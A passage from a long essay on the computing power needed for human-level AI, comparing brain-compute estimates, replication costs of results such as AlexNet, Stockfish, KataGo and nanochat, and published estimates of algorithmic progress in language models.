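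In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes estimates that these would take up about 3 gigabytes as compressed text, and possibly a good deal more. He says the change makes little difference to his conclusion. It does affect the literal claim about one card, because 100 gigabytes would need five RTX 4090s. These would cost about $8,000 at launch prices, which an ordinary laboratory could still afford.

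His second correction, which matters more for training, is that a learner may need memory for a very large number of guesses about the world, nearly all of them wrong, until it can use evidence to pick out the good ones. Most of that memory can be removed once it has learned, which would explain why engineers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. Producing a mind could therefore take much more memory than running it.

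### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physics of brains and computers, agrees with Byrnes that the brain performs something like 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, but denies that a graphics card rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could do the same work. In comments on Byrnes's essay, he points out that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons in the brain have no connection, and most connections are inactive at any moment, so the card would have to fill the gaps with zeros and multiply those too. He estimates that this raises the requirement to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or roughly a thousand cards.

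Moving data is a separate problem, because the processor has to fetch each weight from memory before using it. Fetching 10¹⁴ one-byte weights a second means moving 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes a second. By this count, running one brain-sized network takes about 100 cards, even if their arithmetic units sit idle most of the time.

According to Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, a single graphics processor from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized circuit at the brain's slow pace, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed, so holding the circuit would take about 1,000 of them. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, an engineer who designs AI chips similarly calculated that it would take 960 data-centre processors, costing $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with the rest of the equipment.

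Byrnes replies that all these figures assume one stored number per synapse, which a sensible program might not need. Neurons in the cortex come in closely linked groups of about 100, and a programmer might replace each group with a single unit. Where the brain represents something by a scattered set of active neurons, a program could use a serial number instead.

Cannell doubts that such savings come without a drawback, because compact storage usually requires extra computation. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it must use all its parameters to compute the colour of one point. An ordinary index of the scene takes up far more space but finds the point almost at once. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because they reduce the amount of computation that thinking requires.

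Byrnes tests this idea against GPT-3. If the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a tenth of the cortex handles language and related ideas, a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes about 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes a tenth of that, so the brain does not seem to save any computation. Cannell recalculated and found the two about equal, within the uncertainty. Neither result is strong evidence, since nobody knows whether one pass through a language model does as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought.

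Cannell also says that the 1,000 processors, once they hold the circuit, could run 1,000 copies of it at once, because they would have far more arithmetic capacity than one copy needs. If so, each copy still needs about one processor on average. He and Byrnes disagree about the smallest machine that could run a single mind. That matters a great deal to a university department or somebody with a gaming PC, but a company with a large data centre could afford the hardware on either estimate.

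### From a running cost to a training cost

Suppose that Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is right and that a machine learns as efficiently as a person. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so growing up takes

10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Finishing in two weeks (1.2 million seconds) requires about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the output of 520 processors running at their full speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Byrnes's single card, an RTX 4090, can perform only about 10²⁰ FLOP in two weeks. To fit twenty years of experience into that much computation, the program could use only about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s when running at human speed. Dividing his synapse count by the extra factor of 100 gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, so one card and two weeks are compatible if that factor is real, but not otherwise. Even without it, the card might be able to run a finished system.

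A two-week run would also have to give the machine 520 seconds of experience every second. Byrnes considered such speed-ups in his 2021 essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He noted that DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar in 14 days. At that rate, a run ten times as large would take 140 days, and if it covered 30 years of experience, the learner would go through about 80 seconds of experience every second.

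One possible obstacle is communication between chips. The research group AI Impacts compared how fast brains and supercomputers pass messages, and on its figures the supercomputers of 2015 were slightly too slow to match a brain in real time. Byrnes answers that most of the brain's connections are short. He calculates that if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, only about a thousandth of the traffic would have to pass between chips.

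The other obstacle is experience that can't be sped up, such as handling objects or talking to people. Byrnes expects the machine to get nearly all the experience it needs from recorded video, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end. If he is wrong, adding processors will not shorten the training much.

### Why brains are so much cheaper to train

Byrnes's ratio of the computation used in training to the computation used in a year's work is about 20 for a human engineer. For a language model, the ratio depends on how much text the model learns from. Training on 10¹³ tokens takes about as much computation as generating 3 × 10¹³, and one copy producing 10 tokens a second generates about 3 × 10⁸ in a year, so the ratio for a model trained on 10¹³ tokens is about 100,000. Karnofsky's figure is higher, at several hundred million.

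Shulman has suggested, according to Byrnes, that the difference arises because animals don't live long enough to train their brains fully, so evolution produced large brains that get very little training. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that, for a fixed training budget, a language model does best with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. By that ratio, if the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses were parameters, it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take about six million years at 10 a second. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this explanation, but he doubts that the brain's useful memory is that large, or that a rule for language models applies to the cortex.

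The compute needed to train a machine depends on how it learns, so it can't be worked out from the number of synapses alone. Under the language-model rule, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 10³⁰ FLOP to train a network with 10¹⁴ parameters. The worked example gave 6 × 10²² FLOP for a machine with 10¹⁴ synapses, which is about 20 million times less.

### A lifetime of computation and today's models

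Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used a human lifetime as one of several reference points in a 2020 forecast of AI. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computing cost about $10 million in 2019. She then multiplied by a factor centred on 1,000 to allow for machines being less efficient than brains, giving around 10²⁷ FLOP.

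She based the factor partly on Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice. At 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, hardware performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already draws 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. He is right about energy, but the first such program might also perform far more operations than it needs to, and converting neurons into FLOP does not allow for that.

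Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5% because she thought that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some rich company would probably have built a transformative system already. Byrnes replies that companies can't run the right algorithm until someone finds it. This addresses her objection, but it also means that any particular company's failure to build such a system can't count as evidence against his hardware claim.

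Since then, training runs have passed most of these figures. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, five times the worked example. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the growth in training compute at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3, or roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

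| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20 years at Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Cotra's lifetime estimate, before adjustment | 10²⁴ |
| 20 years at the top of Carlsmith's range | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest runs of 2026, extrapolated | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's lifetime estimate, after adjustment | 10²⁷ |

If Carlsmith's range is right, AI companies already use more computation to train one model than a person's brain performs while growing up. With software that learned as efficiently as the brain, they could then train something as capable as a person without bigger machines. This would be good evidence for Turing's order of difficulty.

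### The case that the brain does far more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that suitable hardware would not follow easily from the right software. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and conclude that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They estimate that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, would perform about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain's computation would then cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, compared with their target of $25 an hour.

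The gap comes almost entirely from their estimate of the brain's computing power. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same chip at the same price would run a human equivalent for $2.50 an hour, a tenth of the target.

They get from 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ in two steps. The first is a factor of about 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons, based on a study that needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of a single neuron from the cortex. But Carlsmith describes that network as an imitation of a detailed computer model of the neuron, accurate to the millisecond and tested on random inputs. The study shows that copying a neuron closely takes a lot of computation, as copying a Super Nintendo exactly does, but the brain's abilities may not depend on that level of detail.

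Their second step raises the estimate by a factor of about 100, because a neuron computes whether to fire even when it stays silent. The point is sound, but Carlsmith had already counted this computation separately, with updates every millisecond or faster, and still estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are less certain than their headline number suggests. They give 80% odds that a general AI will need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times the brain's computation. The low end of that range is about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They think the gap is most likely to close through AI needing 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than the brain, with cheaper chips making up the rest. Like Byrnes, they accept that a human lifetime of experience could be enough for learning. Using their figure for the brain, a lifetime comes to about 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a thousand times the largest training runs of 2026.

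### A principle that researchers might miss

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run a system with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He raises that to 85% for a 2033 gaming PC running such a system at a fifth of human speed or faster. He thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that the brain uses some principle that saves an enormous amount of computation but isn't strictly necessary. Researchers could miss that principle and compensate with larger machines.

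The brain would still prove that a method needing little computing power exists, but that would not help anyone who hadn't found the principle. Byrnes's odds also allow three years for someone to find what the first designers missed, so they don't apply to the first system alone.

He does think the first system could be small. People run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group or a start-up might come across the right algorithm and develop it on whatever machines it had. That is possible if the early, inefficient version already works on those machines. If that version needs 1,000 times as much computation as the efficient one, the same group might try the right idea, see nothing remarkable and move on.

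## Methods that were known before they worked, and what they cost to repeat

At least once, researchers have known the right method before they had computers powerful enough to make it work. The method that came to dominate image recognition in 2012 had been published in 1989. Chess, Go and language models are useful comparisons because in each case people have since repeated or nearly repeated a famous result and published what it required.

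### From postcodes to photographs

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Their convolutional network slid small pattern detectors across the image, so it could learn a stroke once and find it anywhere. They trained it by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the trained network misread 5% of the digits in a separate test set.

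The method worked on digits almost as soon as it was known, and banks were using its successors to read cheques in the 1990s. It took until 2012 to work on photographs, when three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest. Programs in the contest sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could give five answers for each one. AlexNet's five answers left out the correct category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

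AlexNet was the same kind of network, trained in much the same way, but far bigger, with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from. Training the 1989 network took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP (some 400,000 for each digit on each of 23 passes through the images). Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷, or seven million times as much, which would have taken the 1989 workstation about 60,000 years. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, told a conference of chip designers that the history of neural networks is "inextricable from hardware". One of his examples was the perceptron, an early network that stored its weights in motor-driven knobs.

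By 2012 the Toronto team needed only two gaming graphics cards, which any laboratory could buy, running for about six days. That model of card had gone on sale in late 2010, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had come out in 2009. The team combined the hardware and the data within about two years of both becoming available.

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried to find out how much later knowledge would have helped the 1989 team. He rebuilt their network and trained it on his laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than the original. The original images were apparently lost and the paper left out some settings, so he used similar digits from a later collection and guessed the missing settings. Then he added modern techniques one after another.

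| Version (each row keeps the changes above it) | Test error |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% |
| Modern way of measuring the error | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 3.59% |
| Training images also shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) and simpler units | 1.59% |
| About seven times as many training images | 1.25% |

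Without any extra images, the new techniques reduced the mistakes from 82 to 32 out of 2,007, and the network was no slower to run. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the Sun. The 1989 team could therefore have built a much better digit reader on its own machine if it had known how. Giving the unmodified network seven times as many images and a longer training run also reduced its error, to 2.74%. After that, Karpathy ran out of improvements. Many of the later inventions he knew of help only in much larger networks, and he concluded that in 1989 he would have got stuck without "a bigger computer".

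AlexNet already used nearly all the techniques in the table, apart from AdamW. These techniques would have fitted on the Sun workstation, but the photographs and the large network would not. A defender of McCarthy can again argue that the software was wrong, but for this kind of network, 33 years of better ideas did not make up for the lack of hardware.

### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measures how much computation it took to train later image networks to AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown trained well-known designs from scratch on ImageNet and stopped each one when the right label was among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven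 years, chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient.

EfficientNet reached the target after four passes through the training images, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and each of its passes took half as much computation. Both networks trained on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether EfficientNet could have reached the target with fewer.

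The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. The calculation also leaves out the automated search that designed EfficientNet. But Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the newer networks for such an easy target, which lowered the figure.

These numbers let us estimate how much the right software would have helped in 1989. The 2019 recipe needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would still have taken 1,300 years on the Sun. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, had a peak speed of about 2.7 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken more than five years, while the 2019 recipe would have taken about 45 days. Better software could therefore have brought the result within reach of the few institutions that owned such a machine, but not of ordinary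 laboratories, and even those few would also have needed a million labelled photographs.

### Chess on a 1990s computer

McCarthy expected that a better understanding of chess would let computers play it with much less hardware. His example of waste was Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using 480 special chess chips. He estimated that beating a champion by brute force required examining 200 million positions a second. He compared the competitions to geneticists racing fruit flies and thought they had distracted researchers from the science.

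In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke tested the idea with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. He had it play slowed-down copies of itself and measured how much strength they lost. He used the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead can expect to win about three games in four. He calculated that Stockfish running on a 486, a home computer of 1994, would have matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850.

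A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke used direct measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. Programs written at the time did not reach Kasparov's level on home computers until about 2006, so the hardware overhang was about ten years.

In this version of the experiment, Stockfish plays at Kasparov's level when it examines roughly 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion in the three minutes or so it had per move, several hundred thousand times as many. The ratio is rough, because the two programs do different amounts of work on each position and computer ratings do not match human ones exactly, but McCarthy was right that champion-level chess needs far less computation than Deep Blue used. It is less clear that he was right about the reason, because Stockfish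 8 still works by searching. It is much better than Deep Blue at skipping bad moves, but a grandmaster probably considers no more than a few hundred positions.

The experiment also shows that good software can only partly compensate for a slow machine. Reducing Stockfish from 17.5 million positions per move to 1.1 million lowers its rating by only about 100 points, but a reduction by the same factor of 16 from 68,000 positions lowers it by about 900. Hippke suspects that better programs will never make up for more than a factor of 1,000 in speed. Programs that evaluate positions with a large neural network may not run on an old computer at all, because the network may not fit in its memory.

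In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well in fast games. Good home processors became about eight times faster over those years. Christiano, who had asked for this test, explains in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that testing an old program on new hardware can give a different result from testing a new program on old hardware. A new program might beat an old one with 1% of the old hardware, while the old one might need 10,000 times the new hardware to catch up, partly because programmers write for the machines they have. Running the new program on the old machine is the relevant test of the claim that the right software needs little hardware.

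The finished Stockfish program can run on a small computer, but its developers used fast, modern ones to find out which ideas worked. They test changes by playing thousands of fast games, typically with 30 seconds for a whole game. By Hippke's figures, a 1995 Pentium examined about 6,200 positions a second, or about 90 million in a four-hour tournament game. One core of a good 2021 processor examines that many in about 20 seconds. Ten thousand games with that much search would have taken the Pentium more than four and a half years, while the modern core needs a little over two days. A program with a neural network also needs a training run, which takes far more computation than playing a game.

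### Four million games of Go

In 2007 McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous. He thought they lacked the human mechanism of dividing the board into separate fights and then working out how the fights affect each other. Nine years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, although nobody had programmed that mechanism into it. AlphaGo combined convolutional networks, learning from self-play and a search method from 2006. These methods were between ten and thirty years old, but the combination worked within a few years of DeepMind starting on it because Google could supply the hardware.

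AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, it played 4.9 million games in three days, while the earlier version needed 30 million games over several months. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. David Silver, who led the project, said this showed that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume when they equate machine learning with big data and massive computation.

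AlphaGo Zero still needed a lot of computing. The magazine reports that it used four processors and its predecessor used 48, but those counts cover only the chips used to play matches after training. During training, a four-chip machine took about 0.4 seconds per move. At 200 moves a game, one machine would need more than 12 years to play 4.9 million games, so finishing in three days took about 1,500 machines, or 6,000 chips. DeepMind also ran a longer version, which played about 30 million games over 40 days (*Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*). Its rating was 5,185, nearly 1,450 points above the AlphaGo that beat Lee (Colyer 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*).

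Facebook repeated the method with a program called ELF OpenGo, which used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, then did it with about a fiftieth of the processor time. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes his program, KataGo, which also started from random play and overtook ELF's final version after 19 days on about 27 processors of the same type. In test matches, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games.

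KataGo played 4.2 million games in training, almost as many as AlphaGo Zero's short run, so most of the saving clearly came from using less computation per game. The two programs never played each other, so we can't say that they reached the same strength. KataGo began with a small network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation to run as its final one. It also searched deeply on only a quarter of its moves, and it learned to choose moves only from those searches. At first, it examined 600 positions for each of these moves and 100 for each of the others. The shorter searches let it finish more games, which it needed because a whole game produces only one result to learn from.

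Wu also had the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game. A player who loses because of a mistake in one corner learns little from the result alone, but a wrong prediction about that corner shows where the mistake was. Turing had wanted extra channels of instruction for a similar reason. In a shorter experiment without the ownership and score predictions, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Each of the six groups of improvements Wu tested sped up training by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.65, and together these factors multiply to about 9. He thinks the true figure is higher, because several of the improvements helped more as training went on. He attributes some of the remaining gap with ELF to differences in engineering.

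Techniques that depend on the rules of Go contribute a factor of about 2.6 to that factor of 9. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) borrowed several of KataGo's ideas and warns that the best way to divide the computation in one game may not be the best in another. KataGo's fiftyfold saving therefore does not predict how much could be saved in other fields.

The hardware requirement for Go fell within two years from thousands of chips to a few dozen. Wu reports that several people used his code to train programs to strong amateur level on a single processor within days. Learning still required far more games than a person could play. At ten games a day, 4.2 million games would take more than a thousand years.

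KataGo's developers later used the compute they had saved to make it stronger. By the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its newer networks had used more than 15,000 processor-days, about 30 times as much as the original run. That paper also describes strategies that beat such programs but would not trouble a competent human player. A program can match a champion's rating without having all the champion's abilities, so it matters which ability people are measuring when they say a result now takes little compute.

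### GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had about 1.5 billion parameters. Its transformer design was only two years old, but researchers had been training neural networks to predict the next word since the early 2000s. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units. At $8 an hour each, that comes to about $43,000.

In January 2026 Karpathy used nanochat, a small program that anyone can download, to train a model that beat GPT-2 on a score combining 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, his write-up, reports that training took about three hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which rents for about $24 an hour. The total was $73, roughly 600 times less than it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019.

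In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might break down:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (better data).

The hardware factor is the easiest to check. In 2019, one unit cost $8 an hour and had a peak speed of 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a dollar bought about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Eight H100s at $24 an hour provide about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That is 6.3 times as much, which agrees well with Byrnes's figure.

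Byrnes's figure of 5 covers changes to the design of the network and to the rule for adjusting its parameters. It is consistent with the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, where such changes added up to less than a factor of 10 at small scale. "Optimization" here means engineering that keeps the chips doing useful work more of the time, such as programs that move less data in and out of memory. The factor of 8 for data is the least certain. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages selected for their educational value. Byrnes would be shocked if this had not helped a lot on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but he calls the whole breakdown a quick sanity check and has no experiment that separates the effect of the data from the rest, such as one that trains nanochat on pages like GPT-2's.

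The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some independent evidence because its hardware and text source are fixed. Contestants train a small model to a set level of error as fast as they can on eight H100s. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Better algorithms and engineering alone made training 31 times faster, whereas Byrnes allows a factor of 12.5 for both over seven years. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that most of the time saved came from doing fewer FLOP, so Byrnes may have underestimated the learning algorithm's contribution. However, the contest model has less than a tenth of GPT-2's parameters, and contestants have tuned every detail for one target. Karpathy took many of his improvements from the contest but reports that some of its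 other improvements did not work in nanochat.

Nanochat has become cheaper to train since January. By early March, Karpathy and a contributor had cut the training time to 2.02 hours, which costs about $48. The largest reduction, from 2.76 hours, came from switching to a different text dataset, which supports Byrnes's view that data matters. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), a machine-written log from June, lists a record of 1.65 hours. At the same rental price, that run would cost about $40, or roughly a thousandth of the original cost.

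### What the repeat runs leave out

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Karpathy knew what score to aim for and that a model of this kind could reach it. He could also try ideas on a smaller model that trains in about five minutes, although he found that settings tuned at that size did not always carry over to the full one. Facebook and Wu likewise began from a published method that DeepMind had shown to work. The $73 covers one successful run but not the failed experiments or the labour. Similarly, METR points out that the speedrun's record contains only the ideas that worked.

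Training data can depend on far more compute than the run that uses it. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen by a filter that learned from ratings by Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, training Llama 3 70B on its 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 150,000 times as much as a nanochat run. It would be wrong to count all of that compute toward nanochat, which did not train on Llama's text, and Meta built Llama for other purposes. But nobody could have made this dataset in 2019, however cheap the chips. Wu's compute count for KataGo does not have this problem, because KataGo generated all its self-play games on the hardware that he counted.

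These omissions make repeating a result seem to take fewer resources than discovering it. Hernandez and Brown point out an error in the opposite direction, because measurements of this kind start only after somebody has succeeded. Nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, so the factor of 44 excludes any savings from AlexNet itself. They guess that an older game-playing method from DeepMind could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go as well. The idea that first makes a result possible may therefore save more computation than all the later improvements combined.

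The four cases support the claim about training more strongly when a complete recipe is known than when only the central idea is. Once a working recipe for Go was public, one programmer with a few dozen chips could match a result that had taken thousands of chips, and an individual can now afford to train a model as capable as GPT-2. LeCun and his colleagues had the central idea of AlexNet in 1989, but no one could use it on photographs until there were powerful enough computers and enough pictures. The chess experiments support the claim that good software can run on modest hardware, but they show an overhang of about ten years, while McCarthy's remark about general intelligence implies thirty.

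Four successes are a biased sample, though. Historians of AI remember backpropagation and convolutional networks because larger computers eventually made them famous. Ideas that failed on both small and large machines are mostly forgotten, so the remembered cases make it look as if a good idea needs only time and better hardware. The sample also leaves out any published method that needs a machine nobody has built yet.

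## Estimates of algorithmic progress from records of published models

Some researchers study records of hundreds of models, including many obscure ones, to avoid relying on a few famous successes. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its ability. If later models match earlier ones with less compute, developers must have improved the algorithm or the training data. Researchers usually call this improvement algorithmic progress, although most of their methods can't separate better algorithms from better data.

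### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simplest method tracks the smallest amount of training compute that has reached a chosen score, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy. They retrained image networks, but retraining dozens of large language models would cost far too much, so researchers use published scores and outside estimates of compute.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. He took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests). For each of twelve score levels, he drew a line through the models that successively set the record for least compute to reach that score. At a score of 30, for example, the line through five record-setters between December 2024 and September 2025 implies that the compute needed fell 17-fold a year. Across all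 levels, the median is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is 57-fold.

The estimates range from 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at 45. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and it used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Leaving out this level reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25, so the median is the safer figure.

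Scher checked his result against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But Scher notes that the newer model costs more to use. It writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so part of the hardware requirement moved from training the model to running it.

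Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this problem in the comments on Scher's post. He also suspected that developers had trained later models to do well on the benchmarks. He and Scher disagreed less than they had thought. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction at one score level and Shah forecast about a 13-fold reduction, although Shah expected the measure to overstate real progress.

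### Effective compute

The other method fits a single formula to all the models at once. Its central quantity is effective compute, the amount of compute that the methods of some reference year would have needed to do as well:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If the efficiency gain doubles every T months, it equals 2^(m/T) after m months. Suppose T is 8.4 and a developer spends 10²³ FLOP on a model three years after the reference year. The gain is 2^(36/8.4), or about 20, so the effective compute is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

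Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated T from models published between 2012 and 2023. They collected more than 400, of which 231 had the necessary information, and measured ability by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or an older collection of mostly newspaper articles. They then put time into a scaling law:

L = E + A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β.

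L is the loss, E its floor, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the number of years since the reference year. A, B, α and β are constants. The rates a and b measure how quickly developers learn to do more with each parameter and each token. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they settled on one in which the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which later writers round to three. Extrapolating from several of their best versions, they concluded that better methods had helped as much between 2014 and 2023 as 22,000 times more compute would have. (Other papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset.)

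The figure of 22,000 became the starting point for later debate, but it is very uncertain. Halving the required compute every 8.4 months for nine years gives a gain of only about 7,000-fold, and the two ends of the confidence interval give roughly 190 and 17 million. Ho and colleagues also note that no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They estimated separately that the transformer was equivalent to about 7 times more compute, or less than two years of average progress. Over the same nine years, the compute used in training grew about a million-fold. They attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to this growth, and the rest to better methods.

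### Later estimates and their ranges

A measure of text prediction misses much of what people now want from language models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one ability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They assume that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Within families of models that share a recipe, b stays the same, so the scores show how much compute helps. This gives k = 0.168, meaning that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, in compute.

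The weak point is k, which comes from only twelve models in three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The first two families imply reductions of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the third result but find no good reason to drop it.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from METR's measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. They divided the growth rate of the time horizon by its sensitivity to compute to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtracted the growth rate of actual compute. This left algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year.

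Anson Ho, first author of the 2025 benchmark study and joint first author of the 2024 one, collected these and other estimates in the Epoch AI newsletter in 2026.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fitted formula | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least compute for a score | 10× | 2× to 400× |
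| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho, overall judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Ho's own guess covers all training compute, and he says it might change from day to day. He is uneasy about it because tenfold progress each year would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though the two designs look fairly similar.

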